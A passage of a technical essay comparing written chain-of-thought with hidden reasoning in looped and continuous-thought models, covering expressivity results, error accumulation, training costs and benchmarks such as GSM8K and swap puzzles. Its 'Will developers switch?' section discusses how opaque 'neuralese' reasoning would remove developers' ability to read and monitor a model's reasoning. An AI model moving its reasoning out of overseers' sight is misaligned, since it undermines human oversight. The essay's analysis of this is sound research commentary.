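| Edit distance | 32 / 16 | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 94.8 |

The cup game results match the theory best. Combining 64 moves in pairs takes six rounds, and the looped model scored at chance with four loops and perfectly with six. The model using a written chain scored at chance with 16 steps and perfectly with 32.

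On arithmetic, four loops reached 99.4%, while 64 written steps reached 82.5% on expressions half as long. But a full written solution needs far more than 64 steps. It normally rewrites the expression each time it simplifies a part, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the expression's length. Xu and Sato shortened these chains, either by keeping only some of the steps or by removing tokens gradually during training, and reported the better of the two results. The 82.5% therefore measures how accurate a model is when its chain is too short. On the connected-points task, where the written chain listed the connections in the order of a breadth-first search, the model got everything right with 64 steps.

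The experiments also used only loops for hidden computation, because Xu and Sato found Coconut harder to train. The table therefore doesn't show whether continuous thoughts would have done as well. On every task except edit distance, Xu and Sato gave the looped models easier, shorter problems first.

### What a loop costs

Comparing loops with written steps by number of iterations favours loops, because each loop recomputes every position, while a written step adds only one. Evaluating a balanced expression with 1,024 inputs takes ten loops, or 10,240 position updates, while reading the input and writing 1,023 results takes about 2,050. The loops make about five times as many updates, but in ten rounds instead of more than a thousand.

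Xu and Sato argue that waiting time is the fairer measure. When a model writes a token, the chip spends much of its time fetching stored states from memory, and most of its arithmetic units stand idle. A loop puts those units to work, so it can take about as long as a written step. That seems reasonable for one user who wants a quick answer. For a company that serves many users at once, other people's requests can fill some of the idle time, so a loop may cost more even if it isn't slower. (None of this applies to continuous thoughts, which compute one new position per step, like written tokens.)

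### Counting by trial and error

There is one kind of problem where Xu and Sato find an advantage for written steps. Suppose a model has to say how many settings of x, y and z make this formula true:

(x and y) or (y and z)

Two settings satisfy the first bracket and two satisfy the second, but the setting with all three variables true satisfies both, so the answer is 3. With hundreds of variables and many overlapping brackets, nobody knows an efficient way to get the exact number. Trying random settings doesn't work well either, because solutions may be too rare to find this way.

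Karp and Luby found a better random method in 1983. Each trial picks a bracket with probability proportional to the number of settings that satisfy it, then picks one of those settings at random. The trial succeeds if the setting makes no earlier bracket true. In the example, three of the four equally likely combinations of a bracket and a setting succeed. Multiplying the success rate of 3/4 by the total of 4 gives 3. For a large formula, a moderate number of trials gives a good estimate.

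Theorists call a method like this an FPRAS (fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme). For any ε and δ, its estimate is within a fraction ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, and its running time is polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). An FPTAS does the same without randomness, and its estimate is always within a fraction ε of the true count.

A model that samples its written tokens is flipping coins as it reasons, and Nowak and colleagues proved in 2024 that it can imitate any efficient randomised program. It can therefore run any FPRAS. In Xu and Sato's model of hidden reasoning, the output tokens are random but everything before them is deterministic. An ordinary program could reproduce the hidden steps without flipping any coins, so a hidden process that gave equally good estimates would amount to an FPTAS. If some counting problem has an FPRAS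 but no FPTAS, written steps can approximate it and deterministic hidden steps can't. (The proof also requires that fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same type, as it does when one sets x to true in the formula.)

The same argument applies to random sampling. Suppose the model has to choose one of the three solutions with equal probability and write it out, starting with the value of x. Two of the three have x true, so it should write "true" with probability 2/3. To get that probability right, it again has to count the solutions with each value of x.

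There are two reasons to doubt that this is a real advantage of writing. The first is that the assumption behind the separation may be false. Xu and Sato call it standard, but most complexity theorists believe that randomness never makes an algorithm more than polynomially faster, a conjecture known as P = BPP. Theorists usually hope to prove it by constructing generators whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness. If such generators exist in the strong form that theorists expect, running an FPRAS on every possible seed and taking the median estimate gives an FPTAS, which would make the assumption false.

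The other reason is that the advantage comes from the coin flips, which a hidden process can also have. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes NF-CoT, a method that learns a probability distribution over continuous thoughts and samples from it. The loops could also use random tokens in the input as coin flips. In either case the proof would no longer apply, because the hidden steps would not be a fixed function of the problem.

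Xu and Sato's sampling experiments don't help much to settle this question. They had models generate random colourings of a graph with three points and five colours. The written model came closer to a uniform distribution, while the looped model repeated a smaller set of colourings. But three points have at most 125 colourings, so a small network could easily store all the right probabilities. The written model also learned from every step of a random process that recolours one point at a time, while the looped model learned only from the results. The looped model probably failed more because of this training than because of a limit on what loops can compute.

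### With polynomially many steps

If both methods are deterministic and may take any polynomial number of steps, they solve the same problems, those in P. Written steps can solve every problem in P, and Saunshi and colleagues' result that loops can imitate written steps extends this to loops for any fixed input length. Xu and Sato credit Giannou and colleagues with showing in 2023 that looped transformers can carry out polynomial-time computations in general. Loops can't solve problems outside P, for the same reason that written steps can't. Continuous thoughts also match written steps, because a model can always set its next thought to the vector of the token it would have written.

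In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that written steps are more powerful than loops with filler, under standard conjectures. This doesn't contradict the imitation result of Saunshi and colleagues, which allows one loop for every written step. Merrill and Sabharwal compare polynomially many written steps with a number of loops that grows only as a power of log n, which keeps the loops within NC. If P and NC differ, some problems in P have no fast parallel solution, and this number of loops is too few to solve them. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit is an example, since a circuit may be one long chain of gates.

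Long computations also need memory. Written chains and continuous thoughts add a position with every step, which gives them more room for intermediate results. A looped model reuses the same positions in every loop. Without filler tokens, it would have to overwrite old results and would probably run out of space on some problems in P, however many times it looped.

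## Why might written steps still give more usable reasoning?

The theorems about hidden computation show that suitable weights exist. A developer still has to find such weights by training, then run the model on chips that store numbers only approximately. Written steps have advantages at both stages that a theorem about expressivity doesn't capture. There are decent counterarguments to most of these advantages, but they often involve giving hidden computation something that text already has.

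### Learning a rule from answers alone

In a harder version of parity, each example is a string of 30 bits, and someone has secretly chosen eight of the positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees strings with their labels and has to find the rule.

There are about 5.9 million ways to choose eight positions, and a learner that has found seven of the correct ones still predicts the labels no better than chance, because the eighth bit reverses the answer half the time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes many small changes to the weights, each of which should reduce the error a little, but on this problem hardly any small change does. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) cites a lower bound on the order of nᵏ iterations for n bits of which k matter.

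The training examples can also include intermediate results. They then give the parity of each of four pairs of chosen bits, the parity of each pair of those results, and finally the answer, so every target depends on only two earlier values. For each of the first four targets, the learner has only 435 pairs of positions to consider, and the right pair predicts the target perfectly while all others are at chance. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn such a chain by gradient descent, one level per update. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar advantage for the parity of the whole string, where there is no secret subset to find.

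Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, prove something more general about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a rule from examples in its prompt. If the examples divide the task into k steps, the model can fit each step separately and then chain them. The number of examples it needs is

N(ε, δ) = maxᵢ Nᵢ(ε/cₖ, δ/k),

where Nᵢ is the number that step i needs on its own, ε is the allowed error and δ the allowed chance of failure. So the whole task is about as hard to learn as its hardest step. The constant cₖ allows for errors that grow as they pass through later steps. It can grow exponentially with k, so cutting a task into ever smaller pieces stops paying at some point.

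For the secret subset task, Yang and colleagues use one intermediate step, a copy of the string with the irrelevant positions blanked out. Their learner, which fits weights to a fixed set of features, can learn each half of the task but not the whole task at once, however many examples it sees. This is a limit of that kind of learner, since an ordinary program can find the subset from slightly more than n examples by solving linear equations.

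They also gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 100 examples with ten-bit strings. The table gives its accuracy in percent, where guessing gets 50.

| Bits that matter | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 69 | 54 | 48 | 52 | 51 |
| With the blanked-out string | 95 | 94 | 73 | 58 | 50 |

The last column fits the theorem. When all ten bits matter, the "blanked-out" string is a copy of the input, so the second step is as hard as the original task. In another test, GPT-4o had to infer a sequence of eight arithmetic operations from ten examples. It succeeded 56% of the time when the examples showed the result of every operation, 16% when the largest step merged two operations, and 4% when the largest step merged three.

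Steps can also help a learner choose between similar rules. If two rules give the same answer on 99% of inputs, a learner needs about 100 examples to tell them apart by their answers, but one example may be enough if their intermediate results always differ. *CoT Information* (Altabaa et al., 2025) turns this idea into a measure and proves upper and lower bounds on how many examples the steps save.

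Not every procedure makes a good chain of steps, though. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that small models failed to learn tasks that a short program could solve by search, because no left-to-right derivation led to the answer. The models learned the tasks once the researcher replaced the search with a catalogue to memorise.

A defender of hidden computation can still argue that the model needs written steps only during training. Bai and colleagues' multiplication model lost its written steps one by one and still got everything right. Huxiu's *AI真能学会心算？* (2026) reports a proof by researchers at Berkeley and Princeton that a transformer can learn to internalise a chain of thought from polynomially many examples. But I find no comparable way to avoid needing intermediate targets, which usually come from someone's written solution.

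### Facts that never appear together

Written steps also help because ordinary text often states related facts separately. A page about France mentions that its capital is Paris, and a page about Paris describes the climate, but few pages give "the climate of France's capital". *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) argues that writing "the capital of France is Paris" first makes a question about that climate easier, because the model can connect two facts that are common in its training text instead of recalling one that is rare or absent.

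In terms of probabilities, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A).

Suppose each variable has two equally common values and the true P(C | A) is 0.9. The model has never seen A and C together, so its direct estimate is 0.5. For pairs it has seen, suppose its estimate is a weighted average, with 90% weight on the true probability and 10% on an even guess of 0.5. Going through B combines two such estimates, so the weight on the true probability falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the indirect estimate is 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues prove that the indirect estimate is always less biased than the direct one in a simple setting like this, where the variables form a chain and the model trains only on neighbouring pairs.

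They then trained ten-layer transformers on networks of 100 variables. Each training sample contained a small neighbourhood of related variables, and the researchers kept 25 strongly related pairs from appearing together. The models estimated probabilities for those pairs better if they first generated values for the variables in between. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help, and generating relevant ones didn't help when the training samples covered nearly the whole network. A model trained on full samples, including the 25 pairs, needed over three times as much training data to predict those pairs directly as well as the model trained on small neighbourhoods did with steps.

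The theorem doesn't show that B has to be written down. Its learner keeps a separate estimate for each pair, whereas a transformer could look up B in one layer and C in a later one. Prystawski and colleagues' models had ten layers, enough to do this for short chains. But when the models answered directly, their answers mostly reflected how common each value of C was overall, perhaps because the training data did little to encourage chaining facts internally.

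### Rounding after every step

Suppose a hidden state carries a whole number through 100 steps, and each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total error has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. Rounding the final value to the nearest whole number gives the wrong number if the total error exceeds 0.5 in either direction, which happens about 62% of the time.

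If the model rounds after every step, only an error of more than 0.5 in a single step changes the result. An error that large is five standard deviations and occurs in about six in ten million steps, so the risk over 100 steps is about 0.006%. Choosing a token is a kind of rounding. If the hidden state points slightly away from "7" but "7" is still the most probable token, the next pass starts from the exact vector for "7".

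Rounding only helps while the errors are small compared with the gaps between values. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per step, the final number is wrong about 87% of the time with or without rounding, because single steps often land nearer to a neighbouring value.

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, put both cases into theorems. If no error is large enough to change the most probable token, written reasoning ends exactly where it would have ended without errors. (This is close to true by definition.) For hidden reasoning, let L be the factor by which each step multiplies an existing error. After M steps, the expected squared error in a state of d numbers is

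dσ² · (1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the new error in each number. With L = 1.1, our whole number is off by thousands after 100 steps. With L = 0.9, the error levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.23, and a final rounding fails only 3% of the time. Zou and colleagues stress that errors accumulate even when L is below 1, but they stay bounded, which seems at least as important.

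The "noise" in an ordinary hidden state stands for small inaccuracies in what the network has learned and errors from low-precision arithmetic. It isn't random, since the same input produces essentially the same numbers. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how storing numbers in four bits can make a looped model's computation go wrong, because the same layers add the same kind of error in every round. Writing tokens doesn't remove every inaccuracy, because later positions can still read the old hidden states and random sampling sometimes picks a less probable token. A wrong token is also a full-sized error that stays in the text unless the model notices it.

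### Hidden states that correct themselves

To correct errors in its hidden states, the network has to pull each state towards the nearest valid value while keeping the valid values apart. Mathematicians call such a value a stable fixed point, or an attractor. Shrinking all errors by the same factor isn't enough, because it also shrinks the gap between valid values such as 7 and 8.

Networks can learn to keep their hidden states in distinct clusters that resist noise. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained small recurrent networks with noise added inside the network. These networks are an older design that updates one hidden state for each input symbol. Each neuron passes its input through the tanh function, which is steep near 0 and almost flat for large inputs. At an input of 0, noise of 0.1 changes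 the output by about 0.1, but at an input of 3, the same noise changes it by only about 0.001. So the neurons moved to the flat ends, with outputs near −1 or +1, and the hidden states formed a few tight clusters. In the network for base-4 addition, a single neuron seemed to hold the carry.

Although the networks trained on strings of at most 100 characters, they made no errors on strings of a million. When the researchers moved a state out of its cluster, it returned within a few steps. Such clusters keep small errors from building up, as tokens do. *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) had already added a separate network to remove noise from the hidden state, training it to recover states from corrupted copies.

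*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with written steps. The task is a network of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, and a model succeeds only if it gets every value right. All the models were trained on problems with up to 32 values. The ones that wrote their steps did well up to about 40 values, then quickly got worse. A looped model did well on larger problems than that, but its accuracy gradually fell. A version that also rounded its hidden states to a fixed set of symbols after every loop, and was trained to correct errors introduced on purpose, was nearly perfect up to 128 values.

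Altabaa and colleagues conclude that writing one token at a time produces brittle algorithms. I think their result instead supports rounding, which doesn't require language or a single token per step. But the looped model was also trained to produce the correct intermediate values in every loop, and its rounded states consist of variables, operations and numbers that a person could read.

Fixed points also occur in looped language models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that each layer often settles into its own steady state, and *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats reaching such a point as the end of the reasoning. This helps determine when to stop, but it isn't the same as correcting errors along the way, because a long calculation has to keep moving from one correct intermediate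 state to the next.

### Keeping options open

Rounding has a price when the model doesn't yet know which option is right. Zou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between execution and exploration, governed by the probability I of the most likely next token. If I is 0.99, the runner-up has at most 0.01, so noise must change their ratio by a factor of 99 to alter the choice. If I is 0.6, a factor of 1.5 may be enough. But a model that wants to explore B equally promising options should give each a probability of 1/B. Its distance from that even spread is at least

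log B + I log I + (1 − I) log((1 − I)/(B − 1)).

With four options, this is 0 at I = 0.25, 0.27 at I = 0.6 and 1.32 at I = 0.99, where the maximum is 1.39. (The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the even one. The paper states the theorem for the reverse direction, in which the bound can fail: with ten options and I = 0.5, the divergence can be 0.37 while the formula gives 0.51.)

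Zou and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with six continuous thoughts. As they added noise, the accuracy of written reasoning held steady up to a threshold and then dropped sharply, while the accuracy of hidden reasoning declined from the start. Hidden reasoning declined faster on school maths problems than on graph puzzles, where a slightly wrong state can still lead to the right answer.

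The formula is sound for one choice at one moment, but it is less informative about whole methods of reasoning. A written chain can list the branches one after another. Each chain still has to commit, as Zou and colleagues reply, but the model can write many chains and compare their answers. A hidden state can also be undecided and precise at the same time. In Zhu and colleagues' graph search, the output probabilities are spread over many points, yet the clean-up after each step has rounded the state.

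A model can also mix the two methods. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) added a small gate that selects at each step whether to write a token or feed back the hidden state. For training, they kept the most important fifth of the tokens in each step of written solutions and replaced the rest with continuous thoughts. This worked better than keeping random tokens.

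### Examples to imitate and attempts to compare

The internet contains an enormous amount of written reasoning, such as proofs, worked exercises and forum arguments. A model that learns to predict this text also learns to write out reasoning steps. No such collection exists for continuous thoughts. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, credits James Chua with the view that natural language is therefore a strong "local optimum". ("Neuralese" is a popular name for long hidden reasoning.) A developer could retrain a model to think in vectors, but the gain would have to justify the cost of retraining, and the model would still have to translate its thoughts into essays, emails and code.

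Written steps can also help train models to reason in hidden states. Coconut's training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time. Zou and colleagues argue that a curriculum of this kind is necessary, and prove that training without one stays below the best possible performance. However, their proof assumes that the model's own early hidden states are worse than ideal ones by a fixed margin, so it assumes much of what one would want it to show. Looped models avoid the need for such a curriculum because they can learn from ordinary text by predicting the next token.

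The advantage of human examples may also shrink as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, which needs attempts that differ. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so training strengthens the choices in the two successful attempts by 0.75 each and weakens those in the others by 0.25. If all eight attempts were identical, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing. Written reasoning varies automatically because the software samples each token, and each token has a known probability that training can raise or lower.

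A continuous thought has no such probability in the standard version. This limited Zhou and colleagues when they applied reinforcement learning to their mixed model. For a written token, the update adjusts the probability of writing and the probability of the chosen token, but for a hidden step it adjusts only the probability of staying hidden. The content of the thought changes only indirectly, through its effect on later choices.

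Developers can add randomness to hidden reasoning, as NF-CoT does by sampling its thoughts. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes another method, Equilibrium Reasoners, which starts the same hidden process from several different states to see where each one settles. A looped model that also writes can keep sampling its tokens instead.

### The cost of training in sequence

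When a transformer trains on a finished text of 1,000 tokens, every input token is already available. The causal mask hides later tokens from each position, so the model can train on all 1,000 predictions in parallel in one pass. With a continuous thought at every position, the input at position 500 would be the network's output at position 499, which depends on position 498, and so on. A 40-layer model would then have to compute 40,000 layers in sequence.

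The training signal then must travel back through the same chain. If it shrinks by 10% at each of 100 steps, less than 0.003% of it arrives, and if it grows by 10% at each step, it becomes nearly 14,000 times as large. Researchers have known about this problem for 30 years, according to the Aether essay. Common workarounds are to send the signal back through only the last few steps or to introduce continuous thoughts late in training. A slower pass also limits how much data a model can train on in a run of fixed length, and the essay puts the usual maximum at about six months.

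Written reasoning loses part of this advantage in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate each attempt one token at a time. Looped layers avoid part of the problem because each loop processes all positions in parallel. *Solve the Loop* (2026) makes them even less demanding to train with "attractor models", which search directly for the state that another loop would leave unchanged. The training signal can then come from the equation for that state, without passing back through every loop. An attractor model with 770 million parameters beat an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as many tokens.

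### Will developers switch?

The main counterargument, made in the Aether essay, is that a model with hidden recurrence can do everything a model that writes out its steps can, and can also reason at length without text whenever that is more efficient. On this view, better methods will eventually remove the training problems. This is plausible for a model that keeps the option to write, but it gives little indication of when the switch to hidden reasoning would happen, or whether the gain would be large enough to justify it.

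The essay's author is unsure, but expects text to last slightly longer than two prediction markets implied. One market, by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, put the chance that early transformative AIs will mainly use text at 47%. The other put the chance that a leading model will reason in neuralese by the end of 2030 at 86%. These forecasts are closer than they look, because the second market may also count reasoning in a mixture of text, images and video that people can't follow.

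Companies have commercial reasons both to keep readable reasoning and to abandon it. Users and developers can debug a model more easily if they can read its reasoning, and some filters against misuse depend on it. But according to the essay, companies probably would not keep readable reasoning for long if hidden reasoning turned out to be much more capable. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues against using hidden reasoning in leading models at all, because developers would lose most of their ability to interpret the models' reasoning.

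Most of the practical objections to continuous thoughts hardly apply to looped layers, which can learn from ordinary text, run all positions in parallel and still let the model reason in writing. That may be why the first reported move toward reasoning in hidden states by a leading developer was OpenAI's use of looping in Astra. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that, if the report is true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

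By Roger's definition, Astra probably still reasons in text. His test is whether a model can perform more than 100,000 heavy operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, without an intermediate step that a person could understand. The Aether essay lowers the limit to 10,000 and estimates that current models need up to about 500 for a forward pass. If Pachocki is right that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Astra should be far below either limit. Outsiders can't check this, and Sheffield and colleagues have proposed that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

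## How much does writing out steps help on arithmetic and symbolic tasks?

The first experiments with written steps used tasks with a fixed procedure, so researchers could generate correct steps to train models on. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. Some models learned to give the sum immediately, while others learned to write a "scratchpad" first, with one line for each digit. For 29 + 57, the model adds 9 and 7 in the first line, writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 in the next line to get 8.

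Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned to add, while those without one failed even at a billion parameters. On numbers with nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, and those with one did better the larger they were. A shallow circuit can add two long numbers, so the models without a scratchpad failed to learn something that a single pass can in principle do.

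Nye and colleagues also found gains on less mechanical tasks. In trained models, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7% on evaluating polynomials, and from 20% to 41.5% on predicting the output of short artificial Python programs. But on programs written by people, a model trained on only 374 problems got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without. The scratchpad did better once the researchers added more training data. A full trace of a program is long, and a model probably needs many examples before it can write one reliably.

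### Worked examples and model size

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave existing models a prompt containing eight questions with worked solutions, and compared the results with those from a prompt containing only questions and answers. Their hardest arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

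| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Writing out steps made the small models slightly worse, because their steps were fluent but made little sense. The largest models did two to three times as well with steps. Few of PaLM's remaining errors were arithmetic slips, since using a calculator to correct every sum raised its score only from 56.9% to 58.6%. Wei and colleagues read 50 of the largest LaMDA model's wrong solutions and found serious misunderstandings or incoherent reasoning in 54% of them.

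Written steps also helped on two made-up symbolic tasks. In the first, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Writing out steps raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 7.6% to 99%. The prompt's examples were all two-word names, but with steps the model also got 63% of four-word names right, while direct answers failed. In the second task, a coin starts heads up, two people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model says whether it is still heads up. Steps raised the largest LaMDA model's accuracy from 49%, no better than guessing, to 99.6%.

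Neither task needs much serial depth. The model can look up the two last letters independently, and the coin task has only four cases, since each of two people either flips the coin or doesn't. The largest PaLM model solved the coin task without steps. So LaMDA probably had enough layers, and the steps helped it use a computation it couldn't otherwise apply. LaMDA's accuracy on the coin task also depended on the wording of the examples, and was 77.5% and 71.4% with solutions written by two other people.

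### Which tasks gain from steps

Researchers soon used written steps for almost any task that seemed to involve reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this helped by searching 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024. The search found 110 papers that compared written steps with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Written steps improved results by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them.

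Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, while results on commonsense questions and reading comprehension hardly changed. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This criterion slightly favors the theory, because a model that calculates will usually write an equals sign, whatever the question is about.

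One exception was StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Ten of the 14 models did significantly better on it when they wrote out steps. This fits Prystawski and colleagues' account, in which steps help models connect facts that never appear together in training. But Sprague and colleagues saw no overall gain on MuSiQue, which also tests combining facts.

Sprague and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into planning and execution to find out what the written steps contribute. The model first wrote a plan, such as a short Python program for a word problem. It then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to software that ran it. The model missed much of the gain from written reasoning when it answered immediately, and recovered most of it when it worked through the plan. Running the plan in software worked best in most settings.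 The researchers call written reasoning "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

These experiments predate models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that longer reasoning generally helps such models, but accuracy often rises with length and then falls. On trivial problems, they can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for very little gain. They may also write out steps even when told to answer directly, which makes it harder to measure how much the steps help.

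### Errors on long multiplication

As in the cup game, small error rates add up over a long calculation if the model never corrects its mistakes. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100. If the model got each product right 99% of the time and made no mistakes in the additions, it would get 91% of the three-digit problems right and 37% of the ten-digit ones.

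Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found a steep decline of this kind in *Faith and Fate*. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%, but accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to write out every step of the schoolbook method. It was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it for much longer, at a cost of $40,000, made no difference.

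Dziri and colleagues argue that errors compound exponentially and that transformers may therefore be inherently limited on such tasks. But compounding can't be the whole explanation for the trained model. A model that is almost perfect on problems requiring nine single-digit multiplications makes very few errors in each one, so it should still do well on problems requiring 16. It more likely learned a procedure that worked only for the sizes it had seen. They found other signs of shortcuts, such as models getting the first and last digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. These digits depend mostly on the first and last digits of the two numbers being multiplied.

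Nye and colleagues' models had done better on additions longer than those in training, but they had to extend the procedure by only one or two columns. Each extra column adds one step to an addition, whereas the number of products in a multiplication grows with the square of the numbers' length. The written workspace also grows, and the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

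### The "Deterministic Horizon"

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured this decline in 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their main task resembles the cup game. The model gets 8, 12 or 16 items in one order and has to rearrange them into another by swapping neighbours, writing down the new order after every swap. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Any sequence of swaps that reaches the target counts as correct.

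The researchers define a model's horizon as the depth at which its accuracy falls below 50%. This horizon ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models got 17% to 42% right with written steps and 76% to 94% when they could call a program that solves the puzzle. The table shows accuracy in percent by depth for two of the models.

| Model and condition | 1–10 swaps | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 |
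|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, written steps | 87.5 | 64.5 | 43.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o, with the solver | 94.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written steps | 86.5 | 61.2 | 27.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, written steps | 92.7 | 64.9 | 29.3 | 16.9 |

The horizons were similar on other tasks, such as following a program's variables or finding bugs that involve several files. Guo and colleagues fit GPT-4o's results with a formula in which errors become more likely as the chain gets longer:

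accuracy at depth d ≈ exp(−0.02d − 0.001d²/2).

The first term represents a constant error rate of 2% per step, and the second an increase in that rate of 0.1 percentage points with every step. At d = 30, the formula gives an accuracy of 35%, and the measured accuracy was 34%. The accuracy given by the formula falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with about 35 steps without the second term.

### Is there an architectural ceiling?

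Guo and colleagues conclude that the transformer architecture imposes a limit that training can't remove. Their main evidence is the fine-tuned Llama model in the last row of the table, which was trained on 5,000 shortest solutions. Fine-tuning cut its failures on the shallowest puzzles by almost half but raised its accuracy beyond depth 20 by only 0.9 points. Asking the models to reason for longer added only about one point.

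The fine-tuning result suggests a difficulty that grows with depth, but it comes from one small model and a modest dataset. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones are needed to separate a limit of capacity from a lack of data. He and colleagues' four-layer transformer is a clear counterexample to a general ceiling at this depth, since it tracked 128 moves of the cup game in writing without an error. It had only 60 orders to distinguish, but it was also far smaller than any of these 12 models.

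Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in errors to attention spreading over more positions as the text grows, so that less information about the current state gets through at each step. They estimate that one attention layer in a large model can convey about 18,000 bits, while the order of 16 items takes only 44 bits to specify, so they blame a gradual loss of information per step rather than a limit on total capacity. However, the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their formula requires, and they did not measure what might cause the rest.

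In another of the tasks, the model follows an automaton with at most 16 states, so four bits are enough to record its current state. GPT-4o's horizon there was 21 steps, compared with 22 on the swap puzzles. If information per step were the bottleneck, one would also expect the model to track the automaton for longer, because its state is smaller.

The horizon depends on the two error rates, so the formula doesn't imply a fixed ceiling. If both rates were ten times smaller, the horizon would be about 99 steps. Guo and colleagues say the horizon is most sensitive to the constant error rate, which depends on details such as the format of the prompt. Other tests give quite different horizons. For example, Qwen3-32B fell below 50% somewhere between four and eight rotations in He and colleagues' version of the cup game.

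It is also unclear how much of the gap between written steps and tools comes from losing track of the state. On the swap puzzles, a model writing out steps has to find the swaps as well as follow them, whereas with the solver it only copies out the result. It could find the swaps by repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target, but the prompt doesn't mention this rule. Of the failed attempts that the researchers classified across all tasks, the model declared success too early in 21% and got stuck in loops in 11%. Those look like failures of method at least as much as of memory. A program that only applied the swaps the model chose would better test the effect of losing track. Still, the automaton task gives the model all the moves, and the horizon there was just as short, so tracking does seem to be a large part of the problem.

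Guo and colleagues also write that extended reasoning causes these failures. Their experiments can't show this, because they never asked the models to answer without writing out steps. Deeper puzzles need more work, and a model that answered at once might do even worse on them. The study is good evidence that models in use in 2025 were unreliable at long exact calculations in text, and that they should hand such work to software when they can.

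### Tasks on which writing lowers accuracy

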